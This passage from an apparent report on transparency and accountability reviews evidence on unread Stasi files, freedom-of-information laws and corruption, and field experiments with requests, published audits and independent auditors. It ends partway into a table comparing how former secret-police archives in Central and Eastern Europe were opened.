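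Hertwig and Ellerbrock extrapolate from the 973, who are 42 percent of the sample. If the same share of all East Germans who were adults in 1989 suspected they had a file, and all of them had applied, there would have been about 5.25 million applications. The archive had received 2.17 million by the end of 2020, including some 408,000 from West Germany. The researchers conclude that more people have avoided their files than have requested them, but call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

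If 28 percent of 5.25 million people had applied, that would be about 1.5 million applicants, fairly close to the archive's figure of about 1.76 million without the western applications. Some of the difference could come from relatives and from people who applied without knowing whether they had a file. The pool of 5.25 million would have to be about a third smaller before the eastern applicants outnumbered those who did not apply.

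As a second check, the researchers point out that one of the Stasi's main card indexes has about 5.6 million cards, close to their own estimate. This check is weaker than it looks, because some of the cards are for informants and employees, and the Bundesarchiv holds another 2.7 million cards of the same type from the Stasi's regional offices.

The estimate also counts everyone who answered "yes, perhaps" when asked whether they had a file. The archive finds nothing for two-fifths of applicants, so many of the people who never applied would probably have found nothing either. The number who have a file but never applied to see it is therefore smaller than the difference between 5.25 million and 2.17 million.

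### Why some people chose not to read

Hertwig and Ellerbrock use the term deliberate ignorance for a choice not to know something when finding out would be easy and could be very beneficial. To study it, they advertised through a museum event, radio and newspapers for people who believed the Stasi had kept a file on them and had not applied to see it. They asked 134 volunteers to select any reasons that applied to them from a list of 15, and interviewed another 22 at length.

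The most common reason, chosen by 78 percent of the 134, was that the information no longer mattered to their lives. About 58 percent worried that a colleague had informed on them, 54 percent that a friend or relative had, and 44 percent that reading the file would damage their ability to trust. Bureaucracy put off 40 percent. About 39 percent thought they already knew what the file said, 38 percent objected to judging East Germany only by the Stasi, and 29 percent doubted that the file was accurate.

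Lack of relevance does not explain very well why people left their files unread. Of the 105 people who said their file no longer mattered, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also feared that someone close to them had been an informant. One interviewee used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times, but also said that learning an informant's name could haunt a person for life. Another, who suspected a former partner of informing on him, blamed the paperwork, although he had filled in the form more than once without sending it. He then explained that he did not want to read who had betrayed him.

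Others refused on principle. One man said the file was his and he would not beg the reunified German state for permission to see it. None of the interviewees mentioned accountability or punishment, and they seem never to have considered that a file might clear the person they suspected.

The percentages apply only to the volunteers, not to everyone who has not read their file. People who answer a radio appeal about not reading their files have probably thought about the matter more than most. Someone who simply hasn't applied yet, or doesn't much care, has little reason to volunteer. A third of the 134 had belonged to the ruling party. None of the 22 interviewees reported severe persecution such as imprisonment or physical abuse, so the interviews provide little evidence about victims of such persecution who have not read their files.

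The volunteers' reasons for not applying are also self-reported, and they gave them more than 25 years after the archive opened. They chose from a list the researchers had compiled from statements by public figures, suggestions from a museum audience and pilot interviews, and a list can lead people to agree with reasons they would not have thought of themselves. The researchers argue that people who cite bureaucracy often have a more painful reason, since applying is easier than getting a passport. That fits the man who kept filling in the form, but an elderly person who dislikes official forms and faces a wait of more than a year may be giving their real reason.

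### Can a minority of readers be enough?

Under McCubbins and Schwartz's theory of fire-alarm oversight, a right of access can work even if few people use it, as long as somebody reads the records and complains. Suppose an informant reported on ten people, each with a 28 percent chance of applying to see their file. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one applies is 96 percent (1 − 0.72¹⁰). With five people, it is 81 percent.

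People do not decide independently whether to read their files. Friends and colleagues influence each other, and 15 percent of Hertwig and Ellerbrock's volunteers said that they had not read their files partly because most people around them had not. If nobody in a circle of friends reads their file, an informant who reported on them escapes notice, however large the circle is. An informant who reported on only one person, such as a husband or a sister, escapes notice if that person would rather not know. The volunteers' answers suggest that people are most reluctant to look when the informant might be someone that close.

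Those who suffered most seem more willing to read their files. In *The Unread Stasi Files*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Hertwig calls having been a victim a good predictor of whether someone reads their file. This helps scrutiny, because the worst cases are the most important to read about. But Ellerbrock adds that some people feel obliged to read their files to seek compensation or justice, and that it can be painful for them, so the minority who read may be doing unpleasant work that benefits everyone else.

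If one person doesn't request a record, someone else can take their place more easily when the record is open to everyone than when people may see only their own files. Anybody may request a council's contracts, so it matters little which resident does. German law, by contrast, generally lets people see only the information about themselves in the Stasi files, and relatives need a specific reason to see more. If someone never asks to see their file, a historian may still be able to consult it, but the archive has to weigh the privacy of the people in it and may black out names.

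Public release can also reach many more people than those who make requests. WhatDoTheyKnow, a British website, sends requests to public authorities on behalf of its users and publishes the answers. According to Bailur and Longley, people had made over 200,000 requests through the site by 2014, about six years after its launch, and more than 100,000 people visited it in an average week.

A few requesters can therefore be enough, if they choose important records and somebody acts on what they find. American request logs and German application figures don't record what happened after the requests. In 2014, Bailur and Longley looked for evidence of what followed requests and found some indication that government had become more transparent, but none yet that it had become more accountable. They had only about half a dozen studies of online request sites, so they could easily have missed an effect.

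## Comparisons of places with and without access laws

Researchers can ask whether corruption fell after an access law took effect, rather than count requests. This could pick up deterrence as well as punishment. The usual design compares corruption before and after the change in places that changed their law and places that did not. Suppose convictions of officials fall from 30 a year to 24 in a state with a new law, and from 30 to 28 in a similar state without one. Judging by the second state, convictions would probably have fallen by two anyway, so the law's estimated effect is a fall of four.

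This reasoning works only if corruption would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states, so nothing else that affects it, such as a zealous new prosecutor, can change in only one of them. The measure of corruption must also mean the same thing before and after the law takes effect. Access laws almost inevitably break this second condition because they are meant to expose hidden misconduct.

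### Recorded corruption can rise while corruption falls

Suppose that officials in a state commit 100 corrupt acts a year and investigators detect 10 percent of them, so the state records 10 cases. A new access law then deters some officials, and corrupt acts fall to 80. The law also helps reporters and prosecutors, so detection rises to 20 percent and the state records 16 cases. Corruption has fallen by 20 percent, but recorded cases have risen by 60 percent. Recorded cases would fall only if detection stayed below 12.5 percent.

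Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as disinfectant*, tried to use timing to separate an access law's effect on detecting corruption from its effect on how much corruption occurs. They studied convictions of state and local officials between 1986 and 2009 in American states that switched from a weak access law to a strong one. Conviction rates roughly doubled after the switch, then declined as the law grew older. They attribute the doubling to better detection and the decline to officials committing about 20 percent fewer corrupt acts.

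The invented numbers can show both their reasoning and its weak point:

| Stage | Corrupt acts | Share detected | Cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Soon after | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Later, if officials behave better | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| Later, if officials hide their conduct better | 100 | 16% | 16 |

The last two rows look the same in conviction statistics. The 20 percent estimate assumes that detection stays at its new level, but officials may learn to avoid putting things in writing. A strong law could also expose a backlog of old offences, and convictions would fall once prosecutors had worked through it, even if nobody behaved any better.

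Cordis and Warren also looked at convictions of federal officials, to whom state access laws do not apply, and found no similar change. This makes it unlikely that prosecutors had become keener to prosecute corruption of every kind. They may still have become keener to prosecute state and local officials, perhaps after a scandal in the state capital. The changes were also larger where the law had changed more, where officials who broke it faced strong penalties and where the media covered politics more intensively, as one would expect if the law was responsible.

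Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant?*, a critical review of this research, points out that the rise in convictions is only weakly statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Its author also thinks the researchers were a little quick to conclude that more convictions meant better detection. CT by the Numbers' *Strong Freedom-of-Information Laws Reduce Government Corruption About 20 Percent, Study Finds* (2014) headlines the fall in corruption. That figure is less secure than the doubling of convictions, because Cordis and Warren had to infer it, whereas they observed the doubling directly.

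### Countries that pass a law look more corrupt

Studies of whole countries usually rely on perception indices, which score how corrupt a country seems to experts, business people or the public. Most of these studies find that a country's score worsens or stays the same after it passes an access law.

*Freedom of Information Acts and Public Sector Corruption* (Escaleras, Lin and Register, 2010) uses statistical matching to compare countries that have an access law with otherwise similar countries that do not. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, the sample covered 128 countries from 1984 to 2003. The paper found no significant link between access laws and perceived corruption overall, but in developing countries a new law was associated with a significant rise in perceived corruption. Martini reports its suggestion that a law's effect depends on the country's other institutions.

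Costa (2013), in *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?*, treated the recent introduction of access laws in several countries as a natural experiment and checked the results against several indices. The measured quality of governance fell. Perceived corruption rose in the first years after a law passed, apparently in countries with a free press, and did not fall significantly in the long term. Because the laws were recent, there may have been too few later years for a drop in perceived corruption to appear.

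Vadlamannati and Cooray (2016), in *Transparency pays?*, followed 132 countries from 1990 to 2011 and tried to correct for countries choosing whether to pass a law. They also found a rise in perceived corruption, which was greater where the media were freer, campaigning organisations more active and political competition stronger. Unlike Costa, they found that perceived corruption tended to decline as a law grew older.

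Vadlamannati and Cooray attribute the initial rise to better detection. The results on the press fit that explanation, because people who rate a country can react to a scandal only if somebody is free to report it. But matching and similar methods correct only for which countries pass laws, not for a change in how much the raters know.

Perception indices also have biases that conviction counts lack. One sensational scandal may move a country's score more than many small bribes. Raters may score a country as cleaner than it is merely because its government passed an access law. Once scandals stop being news, the score may recover even if officials take as many bribes as before. The later decline in perceived corruption that Vadlamannati and Cooray found could therefore mean less corruption or less attention to it.

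Comparisons of countries at a single date often give more favourable results for access laws, but they deserve less weight. Edson Tandoc, then a doctoral student in journalism, compared countries using 2010 data and found that those with older access laws had less perceived corruption, while the strength of the law on paper made no difference (*Study Correlates FOI Laws, Lower Level of Corruption*, 2013). But Sweden passed its law in 1766 and Finland in 1951, and both countries have other reasons for having relatively little corruption. A 2011 study for Norad, the Norwegian aid agency, looked at change over time and found that control of corruption improved after countries passed a law. In a comment under the review, Global Anticorruption Blog's author objects that the study controlled only for human development and apparently made no allowance for general trends.

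### Laws that follow scandals and laws that nobody applies

The events that lead a government to pass an access law may also lead to more convictions. For example, a corruption scandal in 2000 might lead to an access law in 2002 and to the first convictions in 2004. A researcher would then see convictions rise after the law, although the scandal caused both. This could also explain why Costa found the rise in countries with a free press, since newspapers help to turn a scandal into pressure for reform. Such pressure can be brief. In Argentina, the lower house passed an access bill after the economic crisis of 2002, but the Senate blocked it once the political parties had recovered their legitimacy, according to *Institutionalizing Transparency* (Berliner 2012).

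Berliner argues that politicians accept an access law when they are unsure of staying in power, because the law will also bind their successors. If he is right, many access laws coincide with stronger political competition. A new government may investigate the old one even if nobody has requested a record, and it may pass other anti-corruption measures at the same time. Comparing average scores before and after an access law cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of these other changes.

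Some governments pass access laws they do not intend to apply, which Berliner calls "window dressing" laws. Angola never implemented its law, and Zimbabwe's government used its Access to Information and Privacy Act of 2002 to control the media and harass journalists. A study that records only whether a country has a law would count both as successes for access. If laws reduced corruption by 20 percent in the half of countries where officials applied them and had no effect in the rest, the average reduction would be 10 percent, which could easily be too small for an imprecise corruption index to show.

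Access laws that exist only on paper could explain why some studies find no effect, but not why perceived corruption rises. Better detection and earlier scandals can both explain the rise, and the country studies do not show which matters more. These studies give little reason to think access laws make officials more corrupt.

The wording of a law may matter as well. In *The Rhetoric and the Reality of the Legal Guarantee*, Nam (2014) combined several international indices for 2001 to 2008. After controlling for differences between countries and years, he found that political stability and the quality of public administration predicted how open a country was, but merely having an access law did not. Among countries with a law, those with more specific provisions were more open. But one of his measures of openness was a corruption index, so his results share its biases.

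### A free press needs voters who can punish

In *Transparency and Corruption*, Lindstedt and Naurin (2005) examined what else a country needs before transparency reduces corruption. They compared 107 countries, using press freedom to measure transparency and perception indices to measure corruption. They expected press freedom to reduce corruption only where people could understand what journalists reported and could remove corrupt politicians in free and fair elections. They used education to measure the first condition.

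Press freedom was associated with much less corruption in countries that had fairly democratic elections and an educated population. In less democratic countries with low levels of education, the association was minimal and statistically insignificant. Free elections alone also did little to reduce corruption.

Lindstedt and Naurin use Nigeria as an example. Earlier researchers had calculated that Norwegian levels of press freedom would bring corruption in Nigeria, which stood 108th in the corruption ranking, down to the level of Belgium, in 26th place. Once Lindstedt and Naurin took account of Nigeria's flawed elections, they predicted that it would improve only to the level of Albania, in 81st place. That estimate was so uncertain that they could not say with confidence that Nigeria's rank would change at all.

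Lindstedt and Naurin found that, in democracies with educated voters, a free press went with less perceived corruption. A free press also exposes more scandals, which should make a country look more corrupt, so their result probably understates the link. But these countries may also have better courts or better-paid officials, which could explain the result. The study supports Fox's claim that exposure needs sanctions, but it did not measure access laws, so it does not directly test whether a right to request records adds anything to a free press.

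### The same request sent to many states

More recent American research looks at how officials apply existing laws. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2025), in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency*, collected nearly 100,000 requests filed between 2010 and 2024 through MuckRock, a website that sends requests to public agencies. Its users often send the same request to agencies in many states. In 2015, for example, one person asked 29 state prison departments for their death penalty procedures. Of the 26 requests that had a clear outcome, 10 succeeded and 16 were refused.

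Fisman and colleagues compared identical requests, so they could rule out the possibility that some states refuse more often only because people ask them for more sensitive records. They found more refusals in states where federal courts had convicted more state and local officials per head between 1976 and 2002. The strength of a state's access law was almost unrelated to how often its agencies refused.

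Convictions are an imperfect measure of corruption here too, but differences in detection probably do not explain this result. If openness mainly made corruption easier to catch, the more open states would have more convictions, but they have fewer. The correlation does not establish whether corruption leads to secrecy, secrecy leads to corruption, or a third factor causes both.

Elections provide a better test because states and cities vote at different times. Fisman and colleagues compared how agencies treated the same request when an election was less than 180 days away and when it was not. On average, an approaching election made no difference. In the most corrupt quarter of states, however, it made agencies about 11 percentage points more likely to refuse a request or delay it until after the vote, compared with a usual rate of 37 percent. The finding held when the researchers included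 requests with less clear outcomes, such as those where the agency claimed to have no matching records.

*State Corruption Influences Government Transparency During Elections* (2026), by the same researchers, describes the effect of one such delay. In January 2015, a month before Chicago's mayoral election, someone requested police video of the shooting of 17-year-old Laquan McDonald. The police refused, and the city released the video only in November, after a court case and too late for voters to use it. It later emerged that the mayor's office had worked to hold back details until after the vote.

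Fisman and colleagues also report that states with stronger laws are not systematically less corrupt. Their findings are still compatible with Cordis and Warren's, because if a stronger law first raises convictions and later lowers them, a comparison of average conviction rates can miss both changes. But the new evidence makes weak enforcement a more convincing explanation than weak wording for disappointing averages. Fisman and colleagues also cite research which found that development projects had better results after the donor adopted an access policy, but only where people could appeal against refusals.

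The press seems to help enforce access laws as well as publish what is released under them. *Dark deserts* (Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier, 2025) found that American states with fewer newspapers for their size or population comply less well with their access laws, as do states whose press associations are short of money. Newspapers may make officials obey the law by suing or complaining, but states that have lost newspapers may also have less money to spend on answering requests.

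### What the averages leave out about security files

None of these estimates measures the effect of opening security files. Cordis and Warren used federal officials as a comparison group because state laws could not affect them, and Fisman and colleagues left out requests to federal agencies. Neither study's estimates therefore cover the FBI or the CIA. The country studies do cover national governments, but most access laws largely exempt security files, and a corruption index is unlikely to reflect an unlawful wiretap or an informant's false report.

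An average could improve without any change in the security services. Suppose five of the 100 corrupt acts in the earlier example took place in the security services. If corrupt acts elsewhere fell from 95 to 75, the total would fall by 20 percent, even with those five unchanged. An average effect of zero would be just as uninformative about the security services, because comparing places cannot show what would happen if outsiders could read their files when the law exempts those files.

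Local police, who received 36 percent of the requests in Fisman and colleagues' sample, are the closest thing to a security service in the American data. They often refused requests about their weapons, citing public safety. If officials hold back more when they have more to hide, an intelligence service accused of wrongdoing should do the same, and it has broader exemptions to rely on. But its leaders do not stand for election, so it may not show the extra secrecy that Fisman and colleagues found before a vote.

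## Field experiments with requests, published audits and auditors

Places with strong access laws differ from places with weak ones in many other ways, and comparisons of national or state averages cannot account for all of them. Field experiments avoid this problem by assigning requests at random. If researchers randomly choose which of 4,000 councils get a request that cites the law and which get an ordinary letter, the two groups will contain much the same mix of large and small, helpful and secretive councils. A large difference in the replies is then almost certainly due to the letters.

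Most experiments cover only a small part of the path from a record to a consequence. Some researchers have tested whether officials answer requests at all, and some whether a request gets the requester a better result. Others have studied how people vote after an audit, or changed who pays the auditor. None of the experiments below followed a case from a request to a punishment.

### Do officials answer?

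Spáč, Voda and Zagrapan (2018), in *Does the freedom of information law increase transparency at the local level?*, emailed all 2,928 municipalities in Slovakia to ask for local election data that was not available any other way. Some emails cited the access law, some appealed to the official's sense of civic duty, and some did neither. According to ARMA Magazine's *Management of Public Records and FOI* (2020), an article for records managers, only about 30 percent of municipalities replied. Citing the law nearly doubled the response rate, while the moral appeal had no effect. If each version went to a third of the municipalities and citing the law exactly doubled the rate, about 45 percent would have answered the legal request and 22 or 23 percent each of the others.

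Citing the law mattered most in small municipalities. Larger ones were more likely to answer regardless of the email's wording, perhaps because they have staff who handle requests. Municipalities with independent mayors also replied more often, while those where an ethnic minority predominated replied less often, possibly because of the language. The researchers could not randomly assign mayors or languages, so other differences between the municipalities could explain these patterns.

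A second Slovak experiment varied the amount of information requested. Spáč, Pastarmadzhieva and Zagrapan (2025), in *Freedom of information and the volume of requested data*, found that municipalities were noticeably less likely to answer large requests, but that citing the law removed much of the difference. According to the Brechner FOI Project's *Study: Want better FOI results?*, the 800 municipalities answered 23 percent of large requests that did not mention the law and 48 percent of those that did. For small requests, mentioning the law helped only slightly.

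*Transparency at the Parish Pump*, by Worthy, John and Vannoni, reports an experiment with 4,312 parish and town councils, the lowest tier of local government in England. The researchers asked each council to send and publish its organisation chart, which was little more than a list of councillors and their roles. Half the councils received a request under the Freedom of Information Act, and half received an informal one. The researchers emailed the requests on 2 June 2015 and counted replies until 1 August, well past the legal deadline of 20 working days.

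| Council's response | Informal request | Legal request |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 90.8% | 79.7% |
| Reply without the chart or directions to it | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Link to the chart, directions or background data | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Chart sent | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Chart sent and made public, or a promise to publish it | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The law more than doubled the number of replies, from 199 to 438. But of the councils that received a request they had a legal duty to answer, about four in five ignored it and only 9 percent sent the chart.

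Worthy and colleagues stress that the law made its largest relative difference in the last row of the table, where councils did more than the law requires. They take this as a sign that clerks support openness in principle. But the row contains only about 34 councils that received the legal request and seven that received the informal one. It also includes councils that only said they would publish the chart and some that had already published it.

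The wording of the informal request may also have exaggerated the law's effect. British requesters do not have to mention the law for it to apply, so the researchers had to state that their informal email was not a freedom of information request. Some clerks may have read this as permission to ignore it. A repeat of the experiment in the Netherlands left out this statement and still found a large effect, with municipalities answering 89 percent of letters that cited the law and 65 percent of those that did not. The Dutch response rates also suggest that the English ones reflect the circumstances of parish councils, which often rely on a single part-time clerk, more than access laws in general.

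The requests in these experiments were for harmless information. A clerk who ignores a request for a list of councillors is probably busy or has missed the email in a junk folder, and is unlikely to be hiding anything. ARMA Magazine mentions other research in which officials were less likely to answer requests that could make their organisation look bad, so embarrassing requests may well fare worse. However, the English researchers sent only one email and never complained when they got no reply. A persistent requester who appealed to the regulator would probably do better.

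### A formal request or a bribe

A request can also help the person who makes it, even if the record itself is of no interest. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010), in *Is transparency an effective anti-corruption strategy?*, studied people in the slums of Delhi who were applying for ration cards, which entitle poor households to free or subsidised food. Officials often expect a bribe before they issue one. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light* describes how the researchers recruited about 100 eligible applicants, most of them earning around $1.50 a day, and divided them into four groups:

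- The first group simply applied.
- The second added a letter of support from a local charity.
- The third paid a middleman a bribe of $20.
- The fourth applied and then filed a request under India's Right to Information Act, asking about the status of the application and how long applications usually took. Filing it cost 25 cents.

*Using RTI Rivals Bribery in Fighting Bureaucracy* (2011) reports that 94 percent of both the applicants who paid a bribe and those who filed a request got their card within a year, compared with 21 percent of the others. The charity's letter barely helped. The median wait was 82 days with a bribe and 120 days with a request.

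Much of the 38-day gap arose because applicants did not file their requests immediately. The World's *Study finds Right To Info as good as bribery* (2016) reports Pinto's calculation that, without this delay, a request took only about 11 days longer than a bribe, which implies that applicants waited nearly four weeks to file.

Chance cannot easily explain a difference between 94 and 21 percent, even with groups of about 25 people. But groups of that size are too small to show whether a request is as reliable as a bribe, because the true success rate of either method could plausibly be 80 percent.

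Peisakhin (2012), in *Transparency and Corruption: Evidence from India*, used a similar design for people who wanted to join the electoral register, but also included middle-class applicants. According to *Using RTI Rivals Bribery in Fighting Bureaucracy*, median waits were 164 days for poor applicants who filed a request and 150 for middle-class ones. With a bribe they were 140 and 123 days, and without either they exceeded 300. Peisakhin concludes that the access law comes close to erasing class differences. On these figures, however, bribery came about as close, with a gap of 17 days between the classes compared with 14 for requests. The access law's advantage is that poor people can afford to use it.

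The experiments provide little evidence about why the requests worked. The applicants did not learn anything they could use against an official. Worthy and colleagues cite Peisakhin's view that officials feared that ignoring the law would harm their careers. If he is right, the requests worked as a threat, and officials moved files along because that was easier than explaining the delay in writing.

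This is a real benefit for the applicant, but it falls short of accountability. Nobody examined how the office had treated other applicants, and no official faced a penalty for expecting bribes. The requests may even have moved a few people up the queue at others' expense. If everyone filed a request, the office might speed up, or it might ignore them all. An experiment with about 25 requesters in a city of many millions is too small to show which would happen. Sukhtankar and Vaishnav (2015) were also sceptical of the wider evidence for transparency efforts in India in their research review, *Corruption in India*.

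The result fits a pattern in Tsai and colleagues' review, in which information seemed to do more good when citizens had a strong material interest in monitoring a service and the provider was able to improve it. A ration card meets both conditions because the applicant needs the food and an official can issue the card in an afternoon. Tsai and colleagues warn that researchers are more likely to write up and publish favourable results, so the review may overstate how effective information is.

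### Do voters act on published findings?

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began selecting municipalities by public lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money and publishing the results. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) used the lottery as a natural experiment, studying 373 municipalities where the mayor could stand for re-election. By the municipal elections of October 2004, voters in some towns had seen their mayor's audit, while other towns had yet to be audited.

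The government also audited the second group of towns, but after the election, so Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors with similar records. Suppose auditors found two corrupt acts in town A before the election and two in town B after it. Only the voters in town A could know what the auditors had found in their town when they voted. If mayors in towns like A lost more often, publication was the likely reason.

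Publishing the audits made no clear difference to mayors' chances of re-election on average, since some audits were damaging and others reassuring. But where auditors had found two corrupt acts, such as a rigged tender or payment for goods that never arrived, publication reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 points in towns with a local radio station. A local station helped mayors whose audits were clean.

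Later experiments were much less encouraging. In Metaketa I, research teams planned seven trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda that would give voters information about a politician's performance before an election. The teams agreed in advance on how to measure and combine their results, so that nobody could pick out favourable ones afterwards. The Indian trial did not go ahead. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues combined the other six in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019) and found no evidence overall that the information changed how people voted or whether they voted.

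The Brazilian trial is the closest to Ferraz and Finan's study. Researchers in the state of Pernambuco used flyers to tell voters whether the state audit court had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. Voters said they would punish a hypothetical mayor whose accounts the court had rejected, but the flyers had no detectable effect on support for their actual mayor.

One difference between the lottery audits and the Metaketa trials was the medium. A radio station reaches a whole town at once, so people talk about the news and know that their neighbours have heard it. Rival candidates can also repeat it in their speeches. In the Metaketa trials, voters mostly received the information individually, on a flyer or in a video, and may not have known whether anyone else had seen it.

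The timing also differed. Brazil's federal government released many of its audits months before the vote, which gave journalists and opponents time to use them. The Metaketa teams usually reached voters in the last few weeks, when many had already made up their minds.

The Metaketa trials often gave voters milder news than Ferraz and Finan studied. Ferraz and Finan counted specific acts of corruption and found that the damage to the mayor grew with the number of acts, whereas some Metaketa teams reported on public services or on how active a legislator had been. Even news of rejected accounts may mean little to voters who do not know what was wrong with the accounts or who already assumed the mayor was corrupt.

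Any of these differences could explain the contrast, but no experiment varied them one at a time. The results also differ less than they first seem to, because Ferraz and Finan found no clear average effect either, only one that depended on how many corrupt acts the auditors found. However, the Metaketa teams did separate good news from bad, and neither had an effect. Because they did this and agreed on their analysis in advance, their finding is strong evidence that a flyer shortly before an election does little, but weaker evidence about a scandal that dominates local radio for months.

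Two experiments in Delhi used information obtained under disclosure laws. Before the 2008 election, Banerjee, Kumar and colleagues gave slum dwellers newspapers containing report cards on the candidates' qualifications and the legislators' performance. *Do Informed Voters Make Better Choices?* (2010) found that this increased turnout among them. Higher turnout is only a first step toward scrutiny, since people can vote without using the report cards to judge anyone.

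The other Delhi experiment, which covered 240 of the city's 272 wards, tested how politicians reacted. In 2010, two years before the next city election, researchers told a random sample of councillors that a leading newspaper would report on their performance a month before the vote. The data came from requests under India's access law. Councillors in wards with many slums then spent more on projects that helped the poor. Councillors did not react when researchers gave them useful information without publishing it.

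This is some of the best evidence that access to records can deter poor conduct, because the councillors' conduct improved before any voter had acted on the report cards. But the councillors knew that a newspaper would print the data, and officials under an ordinary access law cannot be sure of that.

### Auditors whom the audited firm chooses and pays

Voters in Brazil had good reason to trust the federal auditors, who did not work for the mayor. Many other auditors work for the organisation they examine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must hire and pay an auditor for an annual environmental audit. The auditor measures the factory's air and water pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. An auditor who reports that pollution is too high may lose the client.

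*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether different incentives would make auditors report honestly. The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted industrial regions. According to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, 233 plants moved to a new audit system and 240 kept the old one.

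The old system had strict rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. Audit firms could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet the regulator thought the reports were so unreliable that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out properly, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

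The new system changed four things:

1. Researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. It could no longer look for a more lenient one or dismiss one who reported bad news.
2. Auditors received their fee from a central pool instead of from the plant. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, chosen at random. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
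4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat readings.

To check how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers sent the same technical staff to a random sample of plants that had kept it. Of the auditors' readings, 29 percent falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but 59 percent did. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, where only 19 percent belonged. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit is useful to a dishonest auditor because the regulator is unlikely to look into it.

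Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, which would leave them at about 6 percent. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Auditors under the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50 to 70 percent of that gap. J-PAL notes that their readings still clustered slightly below the limit, so they probably still understated some of them.

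Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they were randomly assigned, paid centrally and subject to repeat checks. The incentives changed how the same auditors behaved, so the new system did not simply attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to a point where about 42 percent of plants were cleaner. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and was known to use them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of almost 10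 percent of plants for some time.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as one package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. For instance, no group of plants had a randomly assigned auditor without central payment, or central payment without repeat checks. Auditors did become more accurate in the second year, once their pay depended on accuracy, but that comparison was not randomized. Repeat checks might have worked even with auditors chosen by the plants, and central payment alone might have failed, because an auditor could have taken the larger fee and kept inventing readings.

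A reformer who copies only the central pool is therefore relying on something the experiment did not test. The old rules on qualifications and rotation did not keep auditors honest by themselves. J-PAL thinks it reasonable to expect similar results from adapted versions of the reforms in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. Their caution seems right about the size of the effects, but the conflict of interest is much the same wherever a firm can choose and replace its auditor.

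### Secret and technical records

The experiments on requests provide little evidence about access to secret records. Citing the law in a request costs nothing and is worth doing with any record holder, but in Slovakia and England it worked mainly by overcoming officials' inattention. A security agency may answer promptly and still refuse under an exemption, because the wording of a request does not change the law on state secrets.

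Who asks for records may matter more than how they ask. Worthy and colleagues describe an American experiment by Lewis and Wood, who sent 132 federal agencies one harmless request and one potentially sensitive one. More politicised agencies were less responsive. The agencies were far more responsive to similar questions from the House of Representatives committee that oversees them. This comparison is less secure than the English one because the researchers did not randomly assign whether a citizen or a committee asked each question. It still suggests that inspector access can succeed with sensitive records where a public request fails.

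The Delhi ration-card method works only if the requester knows what he is owed and can tell whether he has received it, so it can't help most targets of secret surveillance. It could help someone who has applied for his own file, because he can tell when the answer is overdue.

Auditors had already turned the ledgers into findings that a radio presenter could explain in a sentence, and Brazilian voters had a scheduled election at which they could remove the mayor. Readers of secret or technical files usually lack both kinds of help. Acting on a published finding about an intelligence agency would require persuading a minister, a court or a parliament.

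The Gujarat experiment is more relevant to closed records, because the new audit reports went to the regulator and did not depend on the public reading them. It shows that confidential inspection can change conduct when inspectors have reason to be honest and a regulator can punish what they find. But it depended on a legal pollution limit and on a second reading taken independently of the plant's records. Inspectors of a secret service can seldom obtain such a reading. They may find that a file is incomplete, but if the agency's staff are the only witnesses, they have little to compare it with. Only some technical records can be checked independently. A second examiner can repeat a test of an AI model if the developer provides the same version, but cannot rerun a past incident for which the developer holds the only logs.

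## The opened files of former secret police forces

A working security service can keep most of its files from outsiders. The secret police forces of Communist Europe lost much of that power when their governments fell in 1989 and 1990. Germany, the Czech Republic, Poland, Hungary and Romania later passed laws that opened the files to some readers. Each country also used the files for lustration, the vetting of public officials for past work with the secret police.

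*The "European Network of Official Authorities in Charge of the Secret-Police Files"* (BStU, 2009) is a collection published by the German office that then held the Stasi files, in which the national archives describe their own holdings and rules. *The Opening of the State Security Archives of Central and Eastern Europe* (Maddrell, 2013) compares Germany with Romania in detail. It is a conference draft, but most of its figures come from published works, above all those of Lavinia Stan, a political scientist who studies how Romania has dealt with its Communist past.

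The table gives the rules as these two works describe them, with Hungary brought up to November 2026.

| | Who held the files | What survived | Who may read them | Informers' names | What the law did to informers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
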